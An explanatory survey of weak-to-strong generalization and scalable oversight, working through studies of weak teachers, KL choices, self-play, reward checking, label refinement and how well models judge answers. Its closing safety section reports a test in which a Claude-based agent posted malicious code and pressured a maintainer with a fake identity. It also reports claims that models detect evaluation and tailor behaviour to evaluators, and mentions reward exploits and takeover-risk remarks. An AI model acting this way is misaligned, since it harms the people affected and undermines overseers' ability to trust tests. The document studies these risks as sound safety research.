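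### The first experiment

In late 2023, a team at OpenAI asked what will happen when people have to train models more capable than themselves. They used small models as stand-ins for the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked with base models from the GPT-4 family, which had learned to predict text but had no further training. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The experiment had four steps:

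1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to serve as a ceiling.

The main measure was the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (trained student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

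Performance gap recovered is 0% if the student only matches its teacher and 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

The tasks were chess puzzles that asked for the best move, 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Developers use such predictions as the reward when they train assistants by reinforcement learning, so reward modelling was the task closest to the team's original question.

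| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language questions | About half for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on conversations without ratings |

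Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. The confidence loss is an extra training term that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made small students slightly worse, and it had little effect or did some harm when teacher and student were close in size.

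In chess, Burns and colleagues had the teacher train a slightly larger model, which then trained a larger one, and so on up to the student. This helped most with the largest students. It brought only small gains on the language questions and none in reward modelling.

The poor result in reward modelling suggests that human feedback may not be enough to train models far beyond human ability without new methods. One possible reason is that a base model does not readily represent which reply people would prefer. When the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of both good and bad conversations, the share of the gap it recovered rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training.

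### Half the gap, and still worse

Suppose a teacher scores 60, the trained student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80. The student has recovered 50% of the gap. If it could score only 50 before training, it has gained 20 points, but if it could already score 75, it has lost five. The measure is the same in both cases because the formula leaves out the student's starting score. Training improves the student only if the gap recovered is above

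(start − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

which is 75% for the student that started at 75.

The optimistic results and the harmful ones in earlier sections can both be right, because the experiments started with different kinds of models and made different comparisons. Burns and colleagues started with base models that hadn't yet learned the task, and compared their final scores with the teacher's. The experiments in which strong models lost ability mostly started with finished assistants or reasoning models, and compared their final scores with their own earlier ones. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lost almost eight points by copying weaker models' answers, but it may still have outscored those models.

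One test by Burns and colleagues comes close to measuring a starting score. On seven of the language tasks, they gave a student with no fine-tuning five correctly labelled examples in its prompt. At the largest sizes, this worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on the full set of weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting, and much better at smaller sizes.

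### Why disagreement can be a good sign

The best-known theory of the effect applies to tasks where the answer is a number. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

E(student, truth) ≤ E(teacher, truth) − E(student, teacher)

where E is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. The student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two still disagree after training.

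Suppose two identical houses are each worth $300,000, and a teacher values them at $290,000 and $330,000. The student can only give identical houses the same price, so the closest it can get to the teacher's labels is $310,000 for both. In thousands of dollars, the teacher's average squared error is (10² + 30²)/2 = 500. The average squared difference between the student's prices and the teacher's is (20² + 20²)/2 = 400, and the student's error is 10² = 100, which equals 500 − 400. The student has removed the teacher's false price difference between the houses, which it couldn't express, but kept the average overvaluation of $10,000, which it could.

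The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point and E as the squared distance between two points. Training moves the student to the point nearest the teacher among those it can reach. The proof assumes that the truth is also reachable and that the set of reachable points is convex, meaning that any blend of two reachable points is also reachable. The student could then take a small step straight towards the truth. If the angle at the student between the truth and the teacher were less than 90°, that step would also bring it closer to the teacher, which is impossible because it is already at the nearest reachable point. The angle is therefore at least 90°. As in Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

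Convexity holds when training adjusts only the last layer of a network. If the student can only approximate the truth, or sees a limited number of labels, the bound still holds with some added error.

The bound compares the student only with its teacher. A student that valued both houses at $305,000 before training had an error of 25, and training on the teacher's labels would quadruple it.

In experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, the student's gain closely followed the disagreement. Charikar and colleagues also used the right-hand side of the bound to choose among eight students, each with a different teacher, and on one set of molecules this method selected the most accurate one. But that student's error was 1.07, above the right-hand side of 0.90, so the theorem's exact conditions didn't hold.

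A student's disagreement with its teacher is a good sign only if the student can represent the truth. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the student had the poorer internal representation of the data, the disagreement matched how far the student fell short of its teacher. The larger model wasn't always the stronger one. With little pre-training data, a two-layer network learned a better representation than an eight-layer one.

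### When the student can fit the mistakes

If the student can instead price each house separately, it can match the teacher's $290,000 and $330,000 exactly, so the disagreement is zero and the guaranteed gain disappears. The same happens if the student can price only in pairs but the teacher overvalues both houses by the same amount, because the student can copy that error in full, as it can the pilot's late turn.

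Large language models can fit almost any labels, and Burns and colleagues found that student models began to copy their teachers' mistakes during training. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the data ended. Stopping at peak accuracy, which requires correct labels to identify, would have raised the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and 5 in reward modelling.

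Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, and this may be because a large model can't easily learn to reproduce a small model's mistakes in a short training run. Burns and colleagues warn that their results could therefore be too optimistic about human teachers, because future models will have been trained on so much human writing that they may easily predict human mistakes.

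The amount of data can limit copying even if nothing else does. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and a student with the same capacity and the same training rule, both trained until nothing more changes. In its linear model, the student beats the teacher only within certain ranges of the number of labelled examples. The student learns too little from too few examples and, in many cases, copies the teacher's noise when given too many. If the student is larger than the teacher, either the amount of data or the student's size can keep it from copying that noise, whichever is the tighter limit. The paper cites a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

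### Forward or reverse KL?

Most language tasks have categorical rather than numerical answers, and training usually minimises the forward KL divergence, which puts the teacher's distribution first. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend the reverse order for weak teachers. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to an answer the teacher considers possible, whereas reverse KL mainly penalises it for favouring an answer the teacher considers unlikely.

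Suppose a teacher gives one answer a probability of 80% and two others 10% each, and a student has only two options. It can give the first answer 99.8% and the others 0.1% each, or it can give all three the same probability.

| Student's option | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly certain of the teacher's favourite | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Undecided | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Forward KL makes the student spread its probability across the teacher's answers, because it penalises the student for neglecting the two less likely ones. Reverse KL makes the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely answer, which is better if the other two are noise but much worse if the most likely answer is wrong.

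Yao and colleagues prove a version of the disagreement bound for reverse KL:

KL(truth ‖ student) ≤ KL(truth ‖ teacher) − KL(student ‖ teacher)

The result requires the same two conditions as before, that the set of students is convex and that it contains the truth. Reverse losses reportedly gave better students than forward ones in most experiments and were more robust to wrong labels.

### Choosing a teacher by what the student inherits

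The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one for a student that filters out some errors and keeps others. Suppose two identical houses are each worth $300,000, and the student must give them the same price. One appraiser values them at $270,000 and $330,000, an average squared error of 900 when prices are in thousands of dollars. Another values both at $310,000, an error of only 100. The student settles on the correct price if it learns from the first appraiser, but on $310,000 if it learns from the second.

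Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for any number of teachers, assuming squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. One of their examples compares two situations in which the teachers' average squared error is 5. The student's squared error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, where the large teacher error lies in a direction the student can represent. Giving more weight to teachers with smaller errors can therefore be far from the best choice.

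Agreement between teachers doesn't solve the problem. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the truth differs. Learning from the first teacher increases the average squared error by 1 in one case and reduces it by 3 in the other. Without some correct labels, no number of unlabelled examples would be enough to tell the cases apart. The number of correct labels needed to choose well depends on how many teachers there are and how their lessons differ, not on the size of the student's representation. Collecting enough of them may therefore be practical when there are only a few teachers. The result doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, which isn't linear in the labels.

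### An ability already there

Both the geometry and the experiments depend on what the student knows before it sees any weak labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model in which the right answer depends on one direction among a great many. A student that starts at random is almost at right angles to the correct direction and stays there, even when trained on correct labels. Pre-training can place the student close enough for weak labels to pull it towards the correct direction. Its accuracy then improves until the teacher's bias prevents further gains. The proof guarantees this only for students that start within about 0.6° to 6° of the correct direction, depending on the network, but in simulations it worked from as far as 50° away.

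Yao and colleagues also tested the Pythia and OLMo language models at different stages of pre-training, using hundreds of saved copies called checkpoints. Early checkpoints failed to outdo their teachers. The ability appeared fairly suddenly later in pre-training, and it tended to accompany a simpler internal representation of the relevant concepts. Pre-training isn't necessary in theory, since the students in Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model outdo their teachers without it.

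Training on weak labels can also make a model's existing knowledge easier to use. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe of the base model was right 72% of the time, and this rose to 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. A model fully fine-tuned on correct labels was right 82% of the time. Training on weak labels had made correct information easier to extract with a probe, even though many of those labels were wrong.

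Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical account of this process, which they call feature elicitation. Their student is a small network in which each skill is already confined to a region of possible directions, but its exact direction is not yet determined. A weak teacher that specialises in one skill supplies enough information to find that skill's direction. The number of examples needed depends on the size of the region, not on the size of the much larger space around it. For a region of 100 dimensions in a space of 10,000, it is on the order of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

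The student's other skills survive this training if enough of its network is devoted to them. In the same model, standard SFT on correct answers makes the student forget skills that resemble the one it is learning. This difference may come from the inputs rather than the teacher, because the weak teacher's student practises almost entirely within the region of the target skill, while the SFT student sees inputs from the whole space. Awano and Suzuki tested their theory only on artificial data.

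If elicitation is the main mechanism, a weak teacher's examples help when they bring out an ability that the student has but doesn't yet use. A student that already uses the ability can learn little from them except the teacher's mistakes.

### Small reasoners and large students

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of that condition with long written answers. The teachers were small Qwen2.5 models that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The students were larger Qwen2.5 models without such training. Each teacher wrote one solution per problem for a set of competition problems, and the students trained on these solutions by ordinary SFT. The table shows how students of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored on average on four mathematics tests and GPQA, the graduate-level science test.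 The teacher averaged 30.9.

| Student | Before training | All the teacher's solutions | Only solutions with right answers | Reinforcement learning instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.9 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.9 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 59.6 |

Every student improved on both its teacher and its own earlier score. On MATH, training on the filtered solutions raised the first student's score from 60.2 to 79.0, closing 94% of the gap between the teacher's 59.0 and the 80.2 that reinforcement learning achieved. Without the filter, the student reached 71.2, closing 58% of the gap. The filter requires known answers, so the 94% result came from weak supervision combined with a perfect check on the final answer.

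The same student also improved when trained only on wrong solutions, scoring 70.2 on MATH. It did better with the small reasoning teacher than with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had no reasoning training. Its score with the larger teacher was only 67.2. The students apparently picked up the habit of working through a problem at length. The first student's answers to a set of competition questions grew from an average of 883 tokens to 1,546.

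Part of the gain may simply come from the student giving usable answers more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.1% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

The next table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on all the solutions from an even weaker teacher, which has half a billion parameters. The scores show what happens when the condition holds and when it doesn't.

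| Test | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 41% |
| Olympiad problems | 9.8 | 25.6 | 16.3 | 20% |
| AMC competition | 22.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 36% |
| Minerva (university science) | 9.9 | 13.6 | 26.8 | 60% |
| GPQA | 31.8 | 14.1 | 28.8 | – |

On the first three tests, the student outscored its teacher, which counts as recovering part of the gap, but it scored lower than it had before. On MATH it needed to recover 58% of the gap just to match its earlier score. It improved on the two tests where it had started lowest, and on Minerva it ended far above both its teacher's score and its own earlier one. The measure isn't meaningful for GPQA, because the teacher outscored even the student trained by reinforcement learning. Keeping only the solutions with right answers raised the MATH score to 69.2, so the losses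 weren't inevitable.

Yuan and colleagues also used teachers with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but these were smaller than their students, not weaker. The 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 77.8 on MATH, while its 14-billion-parameter student started at 62.2. None of the experiments used a student that could already reason at length. The closest evidence on such a student is the Olmo model in the previous section, which got worse after more SFT on another model's reasoning.

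One worked example in the paper is also less encouraging than it looks, because the student reached the right answer with the wrong formula. The problem is to find the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten nested subsets of the numbers 1 to 10. The teacher found the right formula, a sum of (n + 1)¹⁰ for n from 1 to 10, but took the last digit of 5¹⁰ to be 0 instead of 5. Yuan and colleagues describe the student as having corrected the teacher's arithmetic, but the student summed n¹⁰ instead. Its final digit was still correct because the two sums differ only in 1¹⁰ and 11¹⁰, which both end in 1.

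### A weak model as a source of temptation

A weak model can also help without supplying any answers to copy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, start from a common problem in SFT: once a model is confident of the right tokens, the loss hardly corrects it any more. Their method uses an earlier version of the same model to show which wrong tokens are still tempting:

1. Fine-tune a base model in the usual way. The result is the strong model, and the base model serves as the weak one.
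2. Choose more often the training examples that the weak model found uncertain, or on which the two models differ in confidence.
3. For each token, average the raw scores of the two models, and train so that this average favours the right token.
4. Discard the weak model and use the strong one alone.

Suppose the strong model gives the right token a raw score of 6 and a wrong one 0. The wrong token then has a probability of about 0.25%, so ordinary SFT pushes its score down with a force of only 0.0025. If the weak model's scores are 2 and 1, averaging the two models' scores gives 4 and 0.5, which raises the wrong token's probability to 2.9%. Because the strong model contributes half of the average, the push on its own score is half of that, about 0.015, which is six times as strong as under ordinary SFT.

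The table compares the method with standard SFT, using averages over seven mathematics tests and two programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics, SFT | Mathematics, new method | Programming, SFT | Programming, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.1 | 69.1 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 66.7 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 77.6 |

Adding random noise during SFT is another way to keep a model from settling too early, but it raised the mathematics averages by only 0.9 and 1.8 points, so the weak model's particular errors seem to matter. Some of the gain came from the choice of examples, which alone raised the smaller model's average on three of the mathematics tests from 54.1 to 56.3. The full method raised it to 59.9.

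The correct tokens in these experiments came from a large collection of solutions written by other reasoning models. Chen and colleagues therefore had good demonstrations throughout, and used the weak model only to decide how strongly to train against each mistake.

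## How should models that match or exceed their human teachers be supervised?

Training on weak answers can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't yet use. But a program that already outplays every human has little to learn from copying human games. People can still judge its attempts, correct some of its mistakes, build automatic checks and set its goals, provided they can do so accurately for work they couldn't have produced themselves.

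### Go without human games

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go. DeepMind trained it first on thousands of games between people and then by play against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017), skipped the human games and started from random play.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games and the other only through self-play. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-trained one 49.0%. The human-trained network also played better at first, but the self-trained one was beating it within 24 hours of training. According to the paper's figures, the self-trained network also predicted the winners of professional games more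 accurately, with a squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. A sentence in the manuscript gives the opposite result.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but was also trained on human games and given hand-designed inputs.

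AlphaGo Zero still learns by imitation. Its loss for one position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where p holds the network's move probabilities and π those of a search that looks ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations. The network's prediction of the result is v, the actual result is z, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term is the behavioural cloning loss with the search as demonstrator.

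As in expert iteration, described earlier, the demonstrator is the network with search, which is usually stronger than the network alone and improves along with it. The final network had a rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. Human games stay at the level of the people who played them. Silver and colleagues supplied only the rules of Go, but those rules score every finished game without error, and few other tasks have such a reliable way to score results.

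### Reasoning without human examples

In mathematics, a program can check a model's final answer against the known one. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give three reasons for training a model without human-written reasoning: it is slow to collect in large amounts, it carries human biases, and a model that replicates it can't discover better methods that people don't use.

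They therefore skipped SFT and trained a base model with GRPO, described earlier, rewarding it for correct answers and for following a simple format. The model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was poor at general tasks such as writing.

DeepSeek brought some demonstrations back for the released model, R1. It started again from the base model, trained it on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then alternated between reinforcement learning and SFT. The table shows scores in percent.

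| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese school olympiad | GPQA (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero, no demonstrations | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the first demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| After more SFT, including general tasks | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
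| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

The second model never had R1-Zero's training, so the drop from 77.9 to 59.0 doesn't mean that demonstrations made a capable model worse. It had improved a great deal on the base model's 15.6%. The demonstrations mainly taught it to follow instructions. The final model, R1, matched R1-Zero on AIME but never reached its scores on the olympiad or GPQA. The human style of reasoning may have lowered those scores, but the developers also trained R1 to stick to one language and to suit users' preferences, so the table can't isolate the cause.

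Guo and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning depends less on large amounts of human annotation than on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. Without a reliable checker, someone has to judge the answers.

### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when both the demonstrations and the judgements are unreliable. They used a small model as a stand-in for fallible people. They fine-tuned it on correct answers to half the training questions, then had it write demonstrations for the other half. They also trained a copy of it as a judge, using pairs that each contained a correct answer and a poorer one that the small model wrote early in its training.

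A larger student then learned from the demonstrations by SFT and from the judge's comparisons by DPO. The last column of the table gives the student's approximate score range over six rounds, for DPO and for the alternative described below.

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Range of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths problems | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 35–39% |
| School maths problems | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 66–72% |
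| Database queries | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | 36–44% |
| Following instructions safely | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 59–67% |

After SFT, every student outperformed its supervisor, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, but scored well below a copy of itself trained on correct answers. DPO, which should have closed some of that gap, added little or nothing and sometimes lowered the score. It did improve the same maths student when a perfect judge made the comparisons, so the unreliable judge was a large part of the problem.

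Ye and colleagues trace the failure to a trade-off in setting β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point in DPO. With a low β, the student learns to give answers that the judge wrongly prefers. A high β prevents this but also keeps the student from unlearning the faults it copied during SFT. On the maths problems, only a narrow range of β gave any improvement. The researchers had already limited the damage by using only the 15% of comparisons in which the judge was most confident; with all of them, the Mistral student scored 32% after one round instead of 36%.

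Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to change the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions from the half it didn't train on, so that it can't repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Have the supervisor compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident judgements.
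5. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the revised dataset, then repeat.

This beat DPO by a few percentage points in all four settings. In maths, it helped the 70-billion-parameter student more than the smaller one. With a perfect judge, the revised demonstrations became about as accurate as a model trained on correct answers, or more accurate.

Ye and colleagues argue that the dataset improves as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. The exact threshold depends on the student. Let g be the share of questions where the new answer would correct a wrong demonstration, and l the share where it would spoil a right one. If the judge is right with probability q, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

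qg − (1 − q)l

which is positive when q is above l/(g + l). With g = 20% and l = 10%, a judge who is right 34% of the time is good enough. If the two shares are reversed, the judge must be right more than 67% of the time. A student that is much better than its demonstrators can therefore benefit from a poor judge.

By the same arithmetic, replacing demonstrations with the model's own output, without a judge, should help whenever g exceeds l. But when Ye and colleagues tried this, performance fell. They suggest that models deteriorate when they train on their own unselected output, an effect that counting right and wrong answers in one round doesn't capture.

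They also tested the method with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds to compare a demonstration with a model's answer. In each of two rounds, workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence about 20% of the time. In one case, a worker had explained a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another worker chose the model's correct explanation instead. Refinement again improved the student more than DPO did, but the instructions were everyday ones that people can judge quickly. Workers accepted fewer model answers in the second round, either because the answers had stopped improving or because they had become harder to judge.

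### Why DPO failed here and worked on weak pairs

In the experiments by Geng and colleagues described earlier, DPO on pairs of weak answers improved several students. One difference is that Geng and colleagues took the two answers in each pair from models of different sizes, so the preferred one was usually better. Ye and colleagues took both answers from the same student, which probably made them closer in quality, and relied on a small model to pick the better one.

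The students also had different starting points. Geng and colleagues' main student had already learned from good demonstrations, so a small change in the right direction was enough. Ye and colleagues' students had just learned from faulty ones and needed larger changes than DPO could safely make. Nobody has trained one student on both kinds of pairs, so we don't know how much each of these differences matters. Choosing preferred responses by model size avoids relying on an unreliable judge, but it can teach the student style markers instead of quality.

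Each round of refinement restarts from a base model, so the results don't show whether refinement could improve a finished assistant without damaging its existing abilities.

### The student demonstrates and the teacher evaluates

*Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, replaces the teacher's demonstrations with the student's own. It attributes the copying of a weak teacher's mistakes to the training objective, which implicitly pulls the student towards the teacher's policy. Yao and colleagues' objection to forward KL, described in the previous section, is similar. In the workshop paper's method, EVE, the weaker teacher evaluates the student's demonstrations, and training keeps the student close to its own earlier policy.

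The advantage-weighting formula from an earlier section shows why this should matter. Its target policy was μ(a) exp(A(a)/λ) / Z, where μ was the demonstrator's policy. In the three-action example with λ = 0.25, the learner's expected value fell from 0.925 to 0.79, even with correct value estimates. If μ is the learner's own policy instead, the same calculation raises the expected value from 0.925 to 0.99.

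Training from the learner's own policy instead of the demonstrator's also protects against a bad evaluation. When the worthless action mistakenly received a value of 1.1, training from the demonstrator's policy left the learner at 0.12, while training from its own policy left it at 0.95, because it almost never took that action. But at λ = 0.05, which gives the evaluations much more influence, the learner fell to 0.83, below where it started.

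This example illustrates the principle rather than EVE's exact objective. The paper reports that EVE clearly outperforms existing weak-to-strong methods and is more robust to unreliable feedback than plain SFT and refinement methods.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Both methods depend on a supervisor recognising a better answer than it could have written. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that this should be possible, because producing an answer requires searching a vast number of possibilities, while judging one requires looking only at that candidate. A perfect judge could also produce a good answer by proposing candidates until one passed, so the two tasks differ in the amount of searching they require. In creative work, where judgement is only approximate, picking the candidate judged best raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a better answer.

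Some puzzles can be very hard to solve but simple to check. One is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that language models learned to check such routes accurately without being able to produce them.

Factual questions require less search, because a model either has memorized the answer or hasn't. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a Qwen-2 model was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at giving them. The paper suggests that checking loses its advantage for facts that the training data covers heavily, and cites other work in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them.

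Programmers can face the same reversal when they automate checking. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) mentions a study in which language models were better at writing tests for programs than at telling which tests were correct. The paper itself is about the difference between checking one solution and listing every acceptable one. A model may recognise a valid answer but leave it out when asked for the full list. People who replace their own judgement with an automatic check therefore have to specify the acceptable answers in advance, and the check will reject any good answer they omit.

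Selecting the right answer from several attempts is another form of judging. In Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025), a model's attempts at GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, included the right answer for 82.8% of questions. The most common answer was right only 45.5% of the time, barely better than the first attempt at 42.9%. The gap between 82.8% and 45.5% overstates what better judgement could recover, because attempts can be right by chance. With four options, ten blind guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

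Judging research is harder still. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments, identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choice could depend on which proposal came first. They also favoured specific detail and conventional methods, even when those features contained the flaw. Real proposals come without a matching correct version and can have several weaknesses at once, so *Tampered ML* treats its results as an optimistic estimate of how well models judge real proposals. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) found that a leading model that wasn't calibrated to experts agreed with their consensus far less than a calibrated model did. Rewriting the uncalibrated model's instructions didn't close the gap. Two model judges may also agree with each other while disagreeing with the experts.

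A judge doesn't always need to be stronger than the model it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how well one model could detect another's errors. On MMLU, detection barely correlated with how much stronger the checker was (0.12), and pairs of equal-sized models from different families did best. A stronger checker did help on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall (0.63), while school maths showed no clear trend (−0.22). The reported significance levels imply that the first two tests used only about a dozen pairs of models, so the MMLU test could have missed a moderate effect. Choosing a checker from a different family also offers less protection than it seems to, because models from different companies often share errors.

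### Dividing the work among people

Dividing a difficult judgement into easier ones can help human judges. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) accepts that this is useful whenever each part is easier to judge than the whole. But some parts of a research question still require judgement calls on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Recombining the parts can also add another error. If five findings each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000 when the errors are independent, but it can be as high as 10% when all five rest on the same assumption.

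Specialists can also rule out answers in their own field without knowing the right one. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition but not know which of the remaining diagnoses is correct. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements to evaluate and train models, with medical and financial questions as test cases.

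A simple case shows how much information they contain. Suppose a question has K options and, for each question, a specialist correctly rules out one wrong option chosen at random. A right answer is never ruled out, while a wrong one is ruled out with probability 1/(K − 1). So

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of the model's answers ruled out

Specialists can help estimate a model's accuracy on four-option questions even when nobody knows the right answers. If they rule out one option per question, and each wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, they will rule out about a third of the model's wrong answers. So if they rule out 10% of all its answers, the model is wrong about 30% of the time and right about 70%. The estimate fails if specialists share a false belief or mostly rule out the obviously wrong options.

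A correction can also replace only the turn where an agent's attempt went wrong, as in an earlier experiment. This keeps the rest of the attempt in the model's own style, but the corrector still has to find the faulty turn and know a better action to take there.

### The safety case for imitation

Imitation has an advantage that test scores don't measure. A learner that copies demonstrations gets no reward for impressing a judge. People can read the demonstrations beforehand, and training doesn't directly encourage actions that never appear in them. Training on scores or comparisons rewards any behaviour that rates highly, including behaviour nobody anticipated, such as luring an enemy off the board in Q*bert.

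In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of a model's answers), told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). He and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described feedback training as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for high scores and not for helping people.

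Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Claude posted malicious code to a software project and used a fake identity to pressure its maintainer. The example shows a model pursuing a task by unacceptable means, but not which part of its training was responsible. Judges also see only the behaviour a model displays to them. In another lecture, reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

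Better judges are one answer, at least for a time. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a summary of a later interview, Christiano thinks better grading and fixes for known loopholes will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. A model can't flatter automatic checks like those used for R1-Zero, but they apply only to tasks with checkable answers, and the model may still find gaps in them.

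R1-Zero also shows why people might keep some demonstrations even when a model reasons well without them. People can't easily supervise reasoning they can't follow, and a few thousand demonstrations helped make R1's reasoning more readable.

Yet imitation makes a model behave like its demonstrator, and SFT on another party's answers can move it further from its original behaviour than reinforcement learning on its own attempts does, as an earlier section described. Imitation may therefore make a thoroughly tested model less predictable. The model also copies any deception or bad habits in the demonstrations.

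A common compromise is to train on judgements but penalise the model for moving away from a trusted starting point. Ye and colleagues' experiments with β, the strength of this penalty, show how much it can reduce improvement when the judge is unreliable. Refinement is a different compromise, in which the final model learns only by imitating demonstrations that people can inspect. An answer that the judge wrongly favours can still enter the dataset, but each round changes at most 15% of the demonstrations.

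### Goals and reasons

People can also describe how a model should behave and leave it to work out the details. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in their training. Someone who can't demonstrate expert work in medicine or mathematics may still be able to explain why an assistant shouldn't deceive the people it works for.

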